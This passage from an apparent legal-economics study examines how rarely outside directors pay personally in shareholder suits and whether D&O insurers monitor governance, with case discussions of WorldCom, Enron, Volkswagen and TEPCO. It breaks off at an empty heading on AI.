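The payments in the table differ by a factor of about two, from $123 million to $240 million. The main known costs differ far more, from $230 million at FirstEnergy to over $20 billion at Boeing. One would expect this if insurance limits constrain settlements more than losses do. The evidence is weak, though, because the table includes only very large settlements and the cost figures are incomplete. A better test would compare each payment with the company's insurance limit, but companies rarely publish their limits. Boeing's limit became public only after Ryan objected to the settlement.

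## When directors have paid from their own pockets

Outside directors, who sit on a board without managing the company, have very rarely paid any of their own money to end a shareholder suit. Executives and controlling shareholders have paid more often, usually because they had gained personally from the conduct in dispute. Germany and Japan hold directors liable for carelessness, which sounds much harsher than Delaware's rule. Yet the best-known case in each country has cost individuals very little compared with the company's loss.

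### Thirteen cases in twenty-five years

In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), law professors Black, Cheffins and Klausner tried to find every outside director of a public company who had paid personally between 1980 and 2005. Court records seldom show who funded a settlement, so the professors also interviewed senior lawyers at 24 firms that sue companies and 67 that mainly defend companies or represent insurers, as well as executives at eight insurers and seven insurance brokers. When someone remembered a director paying, the professors checked the story with others and often learned that the company or an insurer had covered the payment.

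They counted legal fees as well as settlements and judgments, but left out insider trading and payments that a major shareholder made on a director's behalf. They classed anyone who was an executive during the alleged wrongdoing as an insider. They found thirteen cases and thought they had probably missed few. By comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone, and 1,754 of those had settled by the end of 2004.

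| Company | Dispute | Why the company or insurers did not pay everything | What outside directors paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | False accounts | Insolvent; insurers disputed cover | $24.75m |
| Enron | False accounts, employees' pensions | Insolvent; claims far above the limit | $14.5m |
| Independent Energy | Fraud before its collapse | Insolvent; little cover, which the insurer disputed | Part of $2m |
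| Unnamed company | Accounting fraud | Insolvent; little cover, which the insurer disputed | Around $500,000 each |
| Trans Union (*Van Gorkom*) | Careless sale of the company | Settlement above the limit | $1.35m, to charity |
| Ramtek | Securities claims | Insolvent; no insurance | $300,000 plus legal fees |
| Unnamed company | Creditors' claim of carelessness | Insolvent; one insurer bankrupt, others disputed cover | $300,000 to $400,000 |
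| Baldwin-United | Securities claims | Insolvent; no insurance | Legal fees |
| Unnamed company | Securities claims | Insolvent; two insurers refused | Part of their legal fees |
| Peregrine Systems | False accounts | Insolvent; insurers alleged a false application | Legal fees (case still pending in 2006) |
| Fuqua Industries | Deal with a related company | Derivative suit; insurer bankrupt | A small, undisclosed sum |
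| Tyco | Secret $20m fee to one director | Personal gain | The fee, plus a $2.5m fine |
| Lone Star Steakhouse | Directors cut the price of their own share options | Personal gain | Their gains from the change |

Black and colleagues loosely call the first ten cases oversight failures. Most were securities suits over false statements to investors, and none was a derivative suit alleging bad-faith oversight.

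Only the Trans Union payment followed a trial. After the *Van Gorkom* ruling, the case settled for $23.5 million, and the directors had $10 million of insurance. The family that had bought the company paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity, a tenth of his share of the excess. Jerome Van Gorkom, the former chief executive, made the donation for several colleagues who would have struggled to afford it.

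In the other nine oversight cases the company was insolvent, and most of the directors also had serious problems with their insurance. Some were in what Black and colleagues call a "can't afford to win" position, because they had no one to pay their lawyers and even a successful defence would cost them more than a settlement. Ramtek was a computer graphics company in Silicon Valley, where some companies in the 1980s went without D&O insurance in the hope that nobody would bother to sue them. Two members of its audit committee paid $300,000 to settle, which was less than a trial would have cost. Baldwin-United sold D&O insurance to other companies but had not bought any for its own directors.

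Well-insured directors face a serious risk, according to Black and colleagues, only in what they call a "perfect storm":

- The company is insolvent, and the likely damages exceed its insurance limit.
- The suit includes a large claim under section 11 of the Securities Act, or an unusually strong fraud claim. Section 11 covers false statements in share and bond offerings, and makes outside directors prove that they were diligent.
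- Some of the people at fault are rich enough to be worth pursuing to judgment.

Even then, a separate policy for outside directors might protect them.

Insolvency matters so much because a solvent company can pay the damages it owes in a securities suit. If investors turned down that money to pursue the directors, they would spend more on lawyers to collect the same amount, and other investors could ask the court to replace the lead plaintiff.

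This reasoning does not apply to derivative suits in Delaware, where even a solvent company cannot pay the settlement. Fuqua Industries was solvent, but its outside directors still had to pay because their insurer had failed. Black and colleagues recognised this risk, but thought it very unlikely that plaintiffs would have a strong fiduciary claim over an oversight failure. They published in February 2006, nine months before the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the Caremark standard and thirteen years before *Marchand*. Since then, insurers have paid very large sums to settle oversight claims against the directors of Boeing and Meta. Directors' safety in an oversight suit today therefore depends less on the company's solvency than on the size and terms of its insurance.

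### WorldCom and Enron

WorldCom, a telecommunications company, collapsed in 2002 after its executives falsified its accounts by billions of dollars. Bond investors had an $11 billion claim under section 11. The company had $100 million of D&O insurance, but legal costs had already used up $15 million of it, and the insurers were trying to rescind the policy over a false application. The policy had no severability clause to protect the outside directors, and they had no separate Side A cover.

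The insurers eventually paid $35 million and the twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million. Eleven of the directors paid a fifth of their combined wealth, not counting their main homes, retirement accounts and some marital property. The former chairman, Bert Roberts, settled separately and paid a larger share of his.

The New York state pension fund, which led the suit, insisted on these payments. Its trustee, Alan Hevesi, said they would send "a strong message to the directors of every publicly traded company". WorldCom's directors had been extremely passive, but two investigations found no evidence that they knew about the accounting fraud. They would probably have won under Delaware's bad-faith test, but section 11 required them to prove their own diligence. Being held liable for even a small part of the $11 billion claim would have ruined them.

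Insisting on personal payments nearly cost the investors a great deal. An earlier version of the deal, in which ten directors would have paid $18 million, depended on the judge reducing the damages owed by WorldCom's banks only by what the directors paid. She ruled that the law required a reduction equal to the directors' full share of the blame. Mock juries run by the investors' lawyers put that share at 20% on average, which would have cut an $11 billion claim by $2.2 billion. The investors withdrew the settlement and revived it only after the banks had settled.

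Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Investors claimed about $25 billion, including $1 billion from the outside directors and others under section 11. Only $200 million of Enron's $350 million in insurance remained, and legal costs were reducing that by $6.5 million a month. The auditors had told the board's audit committee that some of the company's accounting was "high risk", but the committee's members apparently did not ask why.

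Ten of Enron's outside directors paid $13 million. The lead plaintiff, the University of California, set the amount at a tenth of what they had received for shares they sold while the fraud inflated the price. They were therefore giving back part of a gain, whereas WorldCom's directors paid out of their general wealth. The US Department of Labor obtained another $1.5 million from Enron's directors over employees' pension losses, even though the employees' own suit had settled for the full $85 million limit of a separate insurance policy.

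In both cases a public institution wanted to make an example of the board, and could do so only because the company was bankrupt and the insurance was far too small. Public pension funds also led the Boeing suit, but Boeing was solvent and its directors were well insured, and the funds settled for insurance money alone.

Regulators can make an example of directors more easily than private plaintiffs can, because they do not have to maximise what investors recover. When the Securities and Exchange Commission settles for a civil penalty, it usually forbids the defendant to pass the cost to a company or insurer. But Black and colleagues found no case up to 2005 where it had obtained such a penalty from an outside director for poor oversight. The maximum penalty was then usually about $100,000 per offence, much less than a director could lose in a large private suit.

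### Later counts

A later database gives rates as well as individual cases, though only for securities class actions. Klausner, Hegland and Goforth (2013), in *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?*, found these payments:

| Year of filing | Settlements with a payment by an outside director | Settlements with a payment by an officer |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 13 of 660 (2%) | 5.45% |
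| 2006–2010 | None of 253 | 2% |

The thirteen settlements in this table are not the same thirteen cases as in the 2006 study, which covered twenty-five years and several kinds of suit. The later figure includes settlements reached after 2005, but the earlier search may also have missed some payments.

The second row does not prove that the risk had disappeared. About 18% of the suits filed from 2006 to 2010 were still pending, and only 39% of suits named an outside director. If that share also held for the suits that settled, about 100 of the 253 settlements involved an outside director. Finding no payments in 100 settlements is consistent with a true payment rate of up to about 3%.

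Individuals seldom pay even when the evidence against them is strong. Klausner and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined officers or barred them from running public companies, and investors had sued over the same conduct. An officer contributed to the investors' settlement in only five.

The evidence on derivative suits is thinner. In a 2010 study of federal derivative suits, Erickson found that remarkably few ended with any payment. The Cornerstone Research figures on derivative settlements do not show whether insurers or individuals paid. For large oversight suits, the best evidence is the settlements. Of the seven largest listed earlier, insurers funded at least four and probably the other three.

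The 2006 finding therefore still holds for outside directors who have adequate insurance and have not profited personally. It is much less reassuring for directors who face a derivative suit for more than their insurance covers, because too few such cases have occurred to show what plaintiffs would do.

### Executives and controlling shareholders

Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle and its chief executive at the time, sold about $900 million of the company's shares in early 2001, shortly before it announced disappointing results. Shareholders brought derivative suits accusing him of insider trading. A Delaware court ruled in his favour, but in 2005 he settled a parallel case in California by agreeing to give $100 million to charity in Oracle's name. He also paid the shareholders' lawyers $22 million, and he admitted no wrongdoing.

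The suit involving Wynn Resorts, a casino company, is closer to an oversight case. Steve Wynn, its founder, resigned as chairman and chief executive in 2018 over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denied. Shareholders accused other directors of ignoring the alleged misconduct. In a 2019 settlement, the company received $20 million from Wynn and $21 million from insurers. Boeing's plaintiffs believed they could not combine personal and insurance money. It was possible at Wynn Resorts, perhaps because one rich defendant was accused of the misconduct itself and the others only of failing to stop it.

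Tesla's directors agreed in 2023 to return cash, shares and options worth $735 million, after shareholders claimed that the board had overpaid itself. The D&O Diary ranked this first in its list of the largest derivative settlements, as updated in June 2025. Most of the directors were outside directors, who rarely pay settlements personally, so the case is a large exception. But they were returning pay they had received from Tesla, much of it in options whose value had risen sharply, rather than compensating the company for a loss. The payments at Tyco and Lone Star Steakhouse were similar.

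It is easier to make people pay when they have profited from a transaction, because a court can order them to return a specific sum and insurers generally refuse to cover it. Controlling shareholders are also often rich enough to be worth pursuing without insurance. But rich defendants do not always pay personally. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, settled with insurers' money.

### Taking back executives' pay

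Executives can also lose money through a clawback, in which the company recovers pay already awarded. Under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, its chief executive and chief financial officer must return their bonuses and share-sale profits from the 12 months after the false accounts came out. This applies even if someone else committed the misconduct, but only the Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce it.

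A broader rule took effect at listed companies in late 2023. It covers all executive officers and any bonus based on financial results in the three years before the accounts are corrected, even if nobody did anything wrong. If a chief executive received a $4 million bonus based on profits, and the corrected accounts show that she should have received $2.5 million, the company must recover $1.5 million, even if she has already paid tax on it. The company may not reimburse her or pay for insurance against the loss.

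A clawback is therefore one of the few personal costs that a company cannot cover. But neither rule would apply to most disasters, because an aircraft can crash or a chemical plant explode without making the company's past accounts wrong. The rules also do not apply to outside directors.

Boards can also cancel or recover executives' pay under their own policies and contracts. After Wells Fargo's employees opened accounts that customers had not authorised, its board cancelled or recovered about $69 million in pay awarded to the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and about $67 million awarded to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. McDonald's recovered about $105 million in 2021 from its former chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, who had lied about relationships with employees. These sums are far larger than almost any that outside directors have paid over an oversight failure, but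 a board has to decide to pursue them.

### Germany's compulsory deductible

*Outside Director Liability Across Countries* (Cheffins and Black, 2006) compared six other countries with the United States and found that outside directors had very little risk of paying personally in any of them. The laws differed, but practical obstacles to suing, such as rules that make the loser pay part of the winner's legal costs, led to similar results. Germany has since tried to make some directors bear part of the cost themselves.

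Large German companies have two boards. The management board runs the business, and the supervisory board, whose members resemble outside directors, appoints and monitors the managers. Members of either board can owe the company damages for negligence, and they must prove they were careful. The company cannot remove this liability in advance, as a Delaware company can in its charter.

Since 2009, section 93(2) of the Stock Corporation Act has required a deductible in any D&O insurance that a company buys for its management board. Each manager must bear at least 10% of the damage she causes, and any cap on that amount must be at least one and a half times her fixed annual salary.

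Suppose a director has a fixed salary of €2 million and an insurance policy with a €300 million limit and the legal minimum deductible. Her deductible is 10% of the damage, up to €3 million.

| Damage she owes | Insurers pay | She pays |
|---|---|---|
| €10m | €9m | €1m |
| €30m | €27m | €3m |
| €100m | €97m | €3m |
| €1bn | €300m | €700m |

The director's payment rises with the damage only until the damage reaches €30 million. Above that, she pays nothing more until the insurance runs out, at about €300 million. The deductible therefore gives her little extra reason to prevent a very large loss rather than a moderate one.

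The usual view is that a manager may also buy her own insurance for the deductible, as long as she pays for it herself, because Section 93(2) restricts only the policy that the company buys. With that cover, a €100 million loss costs her only the premium.

Germany requires a deductible for the people who run a company, but section 116 of the same law exempts supervisory boards, whose main job is to oversee those people.

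### Volkswagen's settlement

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on American emissions tests for its diesel cars. Lawyers hired by the company later concluded that two members of its management board had been negligent: Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, and Rupert Stadler, who ran its subsidiary Audi. They found no breach of duty by anyone else on Volkswagen's two boards. The finding of negligence helped preserve the insurance, because German policies normally exclude knowing breaches of duty.

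In 2021 Winterkorn agreed to pay Volkswagen €11.2 million, Stadler €4.1 million and the insurers €270 million, according to Insurance Journal. Smaller payments from two other former executives brought the total to about €288 million. The scandal had by then cost Volkswagen more than €32 billion (Insurance Journal, 2021), so the company recovered about 0.9% of its loss, with Winterkorn's payment covering about 0.035%. His payment was still large for these cases, and probably several times his compulsory deductible, since most of his pay had been variable.

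German law lets a company give up claims against its directors only with shareholder approval, and only once three years have passed since the claims arose. Volkswagen's shareholders approved the deal with 99.9% of the vote, but three of them held about 90% of the votes, according to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, 2025). The result is therefore weaker evidence of wide support than it seems.

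Small shareholders challenged the approval and lost in two lower courts, but on September 30, 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled partly in their favour. It cancelled the approval of the insurers' settlement because the meeting's agenda had not expressly stated that Volkswagen was promising never to pursue other current and former directors over the scandal. As the law firm Oppenhoff (2025) explains, the court sent the dispute over the two executives' settlements back to the appeal court in Celle, which must decide whether Volkswagen had adequately answered shareholders' questions about how much the two men owned.

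Under the ruling, shareholders may need to know how wealthy a director is before they approve a settlement with him. Otherwise they cannot tell whether €11.2 million is all the company could realistically collect or a small part of it. But the court objected to the procedure and did not find that the men had paid too little.

Volkswagen then negotiated a new €277.7 million agreement with its insurers and asked shareholders in June 2026 to approve it and to reconfirm Winterkorn's settlement. Volkswagen (2026) said in its notice of the meeting that it was not asking them to reconfirm Stadler's settlement. He had made much of his contribution by giving up claims to pay, and his later criminal conviction showed that he had never been entitled to that pay. An agreed personal payment can therefore cost a director much less than its stated value.

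The new agreement also limits what Volkswagen could recover if an executive's settlement proved invalid. Volkswagen could pursue him only for damage above the full insurance limits, although the insurers are paying less than those limits. It could not recover the difference from him unless the policy would not have covered him for some other reason.

The shareholders' association SdK has challenged the 2026 approvals in the regional court in Hanover, according to *VW-Vergleich vor Gericht* (Fiedler, 2026). SdK argues that shareholders still lacked the information to judge the deals, including details of Winterkorn's wealth and how the parties had calculated the amounts. The courts are still reviewing the terms of Winterkorn's settlement more than ten years after the scandal became public.

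### Japan's ¥13 trillion judgment

The largest award against individual directors followed the meltdown of three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, after a tsunami flooded the plant on March 11, 2011 and cut the power to its cooling systems. Shareholders of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), sued five former executives on the company's behalf. They initially sought ¥22 trillion, according to Fortune (2022). Japanese shareholders can seek this much because the court fee for a derivative suit is small and does not rise with the amount claimed.

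Japanese directors can owe their company damages for negligence, so the shareholders did not have to prove bad faith. The main question was whether the executives should have prepared for such a large wave. A 2002 government assessment of earthquake risks had led to estimates that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant.

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court held four of the five utility executives liable for about ¥13.3 trillion, then worth $94 billion, over the Fukushima crisis. It found that they had known of the risk of a serious accident and could have prevented one by taking the scientific evidence more seriously. The presiding judge said that they "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility" (Yamaguchi, 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*).

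The Tokyo High Court overturned the judgment on June 6, 2025. The original award was probably the largest ever in a Japanese civil suit, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). The High Court held that the executives owed nothing because they could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). Three months earlier, Japan's Supreme Court had cleared two of the four in a criminal case over deaths linked to the disaster. CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports in *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* that the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died before either ruling. The shareholders said they would appeal the civil ruling to the Supreme Court.

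Even if the award had stood, TEPCO could have collected almost none of it. If each of the four directors had owned ¥1 billion, taking everything would have raised ¥4 billion, or 0.03% of the total. A judgment one-thousandth as large would still have ruined them. Once a possible award would take everything a director owns, the financial deterrent can increase only if the director becomes more likely to have to pay.

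That chance is hard to raise for disasters without a recent precedent. The two Tokyo courts reached opposite conclusions about largely the same warnings, and the High Court ruled fourteen years after the accident. A director deciding whether to spend money on a sea wall could not have known which view would prevail. She could reasonably have expected to argue that the warnings were too uncertain to require action, and that argument eventually succeeded even though shareholders had to prove only negligence. The argument would be stronger in Delaware, where shareholders would also have to prove that she consciously disregarded her duty.

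## Whether insurers watch the boards they insure

Directors seldom pay for oversight failures themselves, but their insurers often do. In theory, an insurer that expects to pay for bad governance will try to prevent it, so insurers, rather than personal liability, would discipline boards. An insurer could charge badly governed companies more, demand improvements before selling them cover, control the lawyers who defend them, and refuse to fund settlements of weak claims.

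Without such measures, insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers in other fields work hard to limit it. *Changing Guards* (Verstein 2022) describes police department insurers that design training, write guidebooks and drop departments unwilling to improve. Nicole Kidman, the star of the film *Cold Mountain*, had knee problems. To get the film insured, she agreed to wear a support bandage, and the producers agreed to use a double for any movement that might strain the knee.

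### What underwriters look for

Law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith tested the theory by interviewing people who buy and sell D&O insurance. *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007) reports 41 interviews from late 2004 to early 2006. They spoke to 21 underwriters from 14 companies; underwriters decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. They also spoke to actuaries, brokers, lawyers, claims specialists and the managers who buy insurance for large companies.

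Underwriters start with a company's finances, because nearly all shareholder suits follow a fall in the value of an investment. They look at the company's industry, market value and share price volatility. They worry about rapid growth, even though investors like it, because an insurer gains nothing from a company's success and may have to pay if the company disappoints.

They then look at how the company governs itself. The underwriters cared more about what they called "culture" and "character" than about things that are easy to count, such as the number of independent directors, which most academic research had concentrated on. They judged culture and character partly by meeting senior managers. One underwriter asked a finance chief whether his company had ever polluted an aquifer. He replied, "It was a small aquifer," and explained why the law was unreasonable, and the underwriter concluded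 that he was a bad risk.

Some of the questions underwriters can ask before a disaster are close to those a court asks afterwards in an oversight suit. A list that brokers used to prepare clients for these meetings included how bad news travels up through the company and whether the board hears about important developments as they happen.

Baker and Griffith acknowledge that their interviewees were not a random sample and that underwriters have an interest in presenting themselves as good judges of character. The interviews also took place soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when insurers had raised prices and become more selective. One broker said that the new attention to governance was already fading.

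### Whether bad governance costs more

Underwriters typically start with a price from a formula based on market value and other financial measures, then add or subtract a percentage based on their judgment of everything else. One broker told Baker and Griffith that this adjustment could move the price by 40% in either direction. Some insurers adjusted the price by up to 15% for a governance score from an outside rating firm.

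These percentages are large, but the sums are small for a public company, and the company pays them rather than the directors. In Baldwin's survey, $5 million of cover cost about $278,000 on average. At that price, a 15% surcharge would add about $42,000, and the difference between a 40% discount and a 40% surcharge would be about $222,000.

Competition also limits what an insurer can charge a badly governed company, because it loses the customer if it asks for much more than its rivals do. Underwriters can be inconsistent too. One broker described an insurer that gave difficult companies good deals at the end of the month if it had not yet met its sales target.

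Canada requires companies to disclose details of their D&O insurance, so Canadian data offer a check on the interviews. Core, in *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium*, used premiums from Canadian companies' shareholder documents and found a statistically significant association between the premium and measures of governance quality. Core also estimated how much of each premium reflected weak governance, and found that companies where this portion was larger tended to overpay their chief executives. Insurers were therefore detecting real differences between companies, though the premiums may not have been high enough to change how the companies were governed.

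*Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*, Baker and Griffith's 2010 book, seems to have left a more negative impression. *Failed Governance*, a 2013 review essay, summarises the book as finding that D&O insurers "do not actually charge premiums that vary with risk". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Core's results. A more plausible reading of the evidence is that insurers try to set premiums according to governance and partly succeed, but competition and the limits of their knowledge keep the differences small.

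Policy limits also keep premiums from reflecting the full size of a possible loss. Most suits settle within the available cover, so if a company could cause a $20 billion disaster, its insurers charge only for the chance of losing their policy limits.

### Demands for better governance

Insurers do even less once they have sold the policy. Baker and Griffith (2007), in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, found that insurers neither monitored governance during the life of a policy nor managed defence costs after a claim. Some insurers sent out booklets on avoiding lawsuits or took part in conferences, but did not make following the advice a condition of cover. According to Verstein, the research found only one hint of an insurer insisting that a company change its behaviour because of governance concerns.

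In 2003, one insurer offered companies the chance of better prices or terms if they let it review their governance. Customers and brokers were extremely reluctant to take part.

Insurers scrutinize renewals less than first sales. They may ask a new customer whether it knows of any facts likely to lead to a claim, which the industry calls a warranty question. The insurer then excludes claims arising from anything the company discloses. Insurers only sometimes repeat the question at renewal, because customers expect continuous cover. A board that becomes less careful after its first year may therefore not have to tell its insurer.

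### Defence costs and weak claims

D&O insurers of large companies usually reimburse legal costs without controlling the defence. At an industry conference that Baker and Griffith attended, lawyers and claims managers agreed that defence costs came to at least 25% of a typical class action settlement. One claims manager said costs of 50% or even 100% of the settlement were becoming more common.

These costs count towards the policy limit, so directors have some reason to keep them down, but mainly in a case that might exceed their cover.

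Verstein argues that insurers agree to settle almost every claim pleaded well enough to survive a motion to dismiss. An insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle risks owing the whole judgment, which discourages insurers from fighting claims. If they fought weak claims and settled strong ones, companies with careless boards would cost more to insure, and premiums could reflect the difference.

This description fits securities class actions better than oversight suits. Most of the derivative settlements in Cornerstone Research's sample brought the company no money, and Broadcom's insurers negotiated to pay less than their policy limits. Insurers resist paying mainly when a claim arrives, after the board has already failed.

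### Why insurers leave boards alone

Baker and Griffith trace the lack of monitoring partly to the people who buy the insurance. Directors want Side A cover before they will serve, so a company has an obvious reason to buy it. Shareholders have a less obvious reason to want the company to buy Sides B and C, which protect its own money, because most of them can spread their risk more cheaply by owning shares in many companies.

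Monitoring could justify the expense of the insurance, because shareholders would be paying for an expert with its own money at stake to watch the board. Since insurers do not monitor, Baker and Griffith conclude that managers buy the cover largely for their own benefit. It protects them from the financial consequences of a suit and spreads the cost over several years of premiums, so that one bad year does not reduce their bonuses or get them fired. Managers also have good reason to prefer an insurer that does not monitor them.

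Kevin LaCroix, one of the people they interviewed, had run a D&O insurance business that offered advice on preventing lawsuits. It failed commercially. Writing in The D&O Diary in 2006, he gave several reasons:

- Companies did not want to spend time on the advice, even when it was free, if a competitor would sell them the same cover without it.
- Many companies distrusted insurers, and some outside lawyers saw the service as competition or as a trick to deny claims later.
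- Prices were already so low that the insurer could not offer a convincing discount for good behaviour.
- Advice that senior executives would take seriously required expensive staff.
- A sprinkler has an obvious effect on a fire, but a company can do everything right and still face a suit.

LaCroix rejected the idea that insurance makes managers behave worse. In his experience, they worried more about regulators, prosecutors and public disgrace, and did not think about their D&O policy before making a decision. He had a stake in the industry's reputation, and had recently become a broker who hoped to sell similar advice. Still, the failure of his own business is useful evidence, because he had wanted monitoring to work and had lost money trying it.

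Insurers may also have little reason to monitor boards because each one covers only a small part of a very large loss. Suppose thirty insurers each provide $10 million of a company's $300 million in liability cover, and the company has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost it $20 billion and use up all the cover. A monitoring programme that halved this chance would save the company an average of $100 million a year, but it would save the insurers only $1.5 million in total, or $50,000 each. An insurer that spent $200,000 on the programme would lose money, while the other twenty-nine would benefit without paying. The primary insurer has more to gain because it also pays for smaller claims, but it still bears only a tiny part of the worst losses.

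### Recovering losses through later premiums

Verstein thinks insurers could monitor boards at a reasonable cost. They already investigate new customers, and they see confidential information about claims across many companies. He argues that they choose not to because they can recover their losses from the same customer later.

He distinguishes active from passive insurers. An active insurer works out how risky a customer is, charges accordingly and tries to reduce the risk. A passive insurer does little of this and just raises the price after a claim.

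In his example, a director has a 5% chance each year of costing the insurer $20 million, so the fair premium is $1 million. An active insurer charges that from the start. A passive insurer charges $600,000, the fair premium for a typical director, who has a 3% chance of such a claim. If the claim comes in the first year, the passive insurer raises the premium to $1.02 million for the next twenty years. Both insurers collect $21 million over the 21 years, but only the active one had a reason to make the director more careful.

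The passive insurer depends on customers staying after a claim. If the customer leaves straight after the claim, the insurer has paid $20 million and received $600,000. Verstein cites figures from the broker Aon showing that 93% to 96% of customers stayed with their insurer each year from 2012 to 2018. He argues that managers have good reason to stay, because a passive insurer leaves them alone and the higher premiums may come due after they have collected their bonuses and retired.

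However, high renewal rates are weak evidence for this account. Customers would also stay if their insurer matched every lower offer, and an insurer that did so could not charge extra to recover an old loss. Verstein's theory works only if customers tolerate overcharging for years, but Baker and Griffith found underwriters who were acutely aware of their rivals' prices and believed they would lose business if they overcharged.

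Research by Donelson and Yust, which Verstein cites, found that premiums rise significantly when a securities suit settles but not when a court dismisses it. A passive insurer would set premiums this way because a settlement usually costs it more than a dismissal. An active insurer would do the same if it treated a settlement as a sign of bad governance. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether premiums fall again once the insurer has recovered its money.

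### Whether more insurance leads to worse conduct

If insurers do little to offset moral hazard, companies with more cover might behave worse. Several studies have found a link of this kind. Chalmers, Dann and Harford (2002) examined 72 American companies that went public between 1992 and 1996. Those that bought more D&O cover at the time tended to have worse share returns over the next three years. Lin, Officer and Zou (2011) studied takeovers by Canadian companies and found that investors reacted less favourably when the buyer's managers had more cover. *On Lawsuits, Corporate Governance, and Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance*, which also uses Canadian data, found that companies with D&O insurance were more likely to be sued.

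Managers who know that their company is risky have more reason to buy cover, which economists call adverse selection. These results therefore do not by themselves show that insurance caused the problems. The table gives both possible explanations for each finding.

| Finding | Moral hazard | Adverse selection |
|---|---|---|
| High cover when shares are first sold, poor returns later | Protected managers run the company badly | Managers know the shares are overpriced and expect a suit |
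| High cover, worse reaction to takeovers | Protected managers overpay | Managers who plan risky takeovers buy more cover first |
| Insured companies face more suits | Protected managers breach their duties more often | Companies that expect suits buy insurance |

Another possible explanation for the last finding is that plaintiffs' lawyers prefer defendants with insurance. Chalmers and colleagues emphasised adverse selection, since managers selling overpriced shares would know that investors might sue. Lin and colleagues favoured moral hazard.

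Laws that force many companies to change their insurance policies at once, such as Germany's compulsory deductible, can provide a better test because the change does not depend on how risky each company considers itself. Verstein cites Lin, Officer, Schmid and Zou's 2019 study of mandatory policy changes as evidence that a policy's structure matters, not just whether a company has one.

Other studies that Verstein cites link higher cover to more corrections of published accounts and a higher cost of raising money from shareholders, but research on China and Taiwan associates D&O insurance with better governance. Almost all of this work measures takeovers, accounts or share prices, which do not show whether an insured board pays less attention to product safety, which matters most in a case like Boeing's or Blue Bell's.

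### Rotation, disclosure and coinsurance

Verstein proposes requiring companies to change insurers at least every five years. An insurer that knew it would soon lose the customer could not count on recovering its losses later, so it would have to price the risk correctly and try to reduce it. He compares this with the rule that the partner in charge of a company's audit must change every five years.

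The D&O Diary's *A Critique of Requiring Mandatory D&O Insurer Rotation* (2020) raises practical objections to rotation. If every insurer in a large tower had to leave, a company might struggle to find enough replacements, since those already in the tower could be the only ones that cover its kind of risk. If only the primary insurer had to leave, the excess insurers could remain as passive as before. A company might also have to change insurers during a dispute over a claim, or when few insurers were accepting new business. LaCroix added that the industry would be surprised to learn it suffered from "excessive loyalty", and that insurers judge their results across all their customers rather than trying to recover each customer's losses separately.

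Another difficulty is that D&O policies are claims-made, meaning they cover claims made during the policy period. An insurer in its final year with a company would therefore gain little by persuading the board to fix a problem that might cause a disaster two years later. Rotation would encourage insurers to look for suits that were about to be filed, but it could weaken whatever interest they have in problems that take longer to cause harm.

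Baker and Griffith prefer that companies disclose more about their D&O insurance. American rules require companies to disclose little beyond the existence and general effect of this insurance. If companies published their premiums, limits and other terms, investors could see which boards insurers considered risky and pay less for those companies' shares. Investors would have to allow for company size, industry and policy terms, and compare only policies sold at about the same time, because premiums rise and fall across the whole market.

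Canada's experience suggests that the information has some value but that investors may not use it fully. Boyer (2008), in *Three Insights From the Canadian D&O Insurance Market*, found that an investor could have profited by buying shares in companies that paid a high price per dollar of cover and selling shares in those that paid a low one. This strategy should not have worked if share prices already fully reflected the published insurance prices. Disclosure could also help plaintiffs, who would know how much insurance money to ask for.

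Their other proposal is coinsurance, in which the company pays a share of each loss. With 20% coinsurance, a company would pay $10 million of a $50 million securities settlement and its insurers would pay $40 million. Unlike a retention, this amount grows with the settlement. The company would have more reason to control legal costs and resist weak claims.

Coinsurance would work differently in an oversight suit. A Delaware company cannot pay its directors' share of a derivative settlement, so coinsurance that applied only to Sides B and C would affect defence costs but leave the settlement fully insured. If it also applied to Side A, the directors would have to pay the uninsured share. With 20% coinsurance, Boeing's directors would have had to pay $47.5 million of their $237.5 million settlement. That would restore personal deterrence, but many part-time directors would refuse to serve on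 those terms, and those who served would be much less willing to settle.

Disclosure would be the easiest of these proposals to try, because it does not restrict what insurers can sell. But it relies on shareholders to notice a high premium and pressure the board, and it would not make directors pay anything.

### Insurers as private regulators

The argument over D&O insurance is part of a wider one about whether insurers can do the work of regulators. Ben-Shahar and Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), are optimistic because insurers have data on losses and money at stake, and can use prices and conditions to make customers safer. Abraham and Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), argue that this view overstates how much insurers do to prevent harm.

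D&O insurance fits the sceptical view better. A fire insurer learns from thousands of similar fires and can require the same sprinklers in thousands of buildings. But boards fail for reasons specific to their company, and most of the relevant information is inside the company. An insurer would have to spend heavily to understand one customer and could reuse little of what it learned. Writing about large derivative suits in The D&O Diary, LaCroix doubted that boards would ever give insurers enough access to prevent them, and thought that any prevention programme would end up addressing "the last big loss".

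Miazad (2024) describes a possible exception. She finds, from interviews with insurance experts, that D&O insurers are beginning to monitor how companies govern climate risk. She argues that they do so because climate change threatens the insurance industry's own finances. An insurer that also covers homes against floods and fires could lose much more than its share of one company's D&O tower.

### What insurers ask about AI

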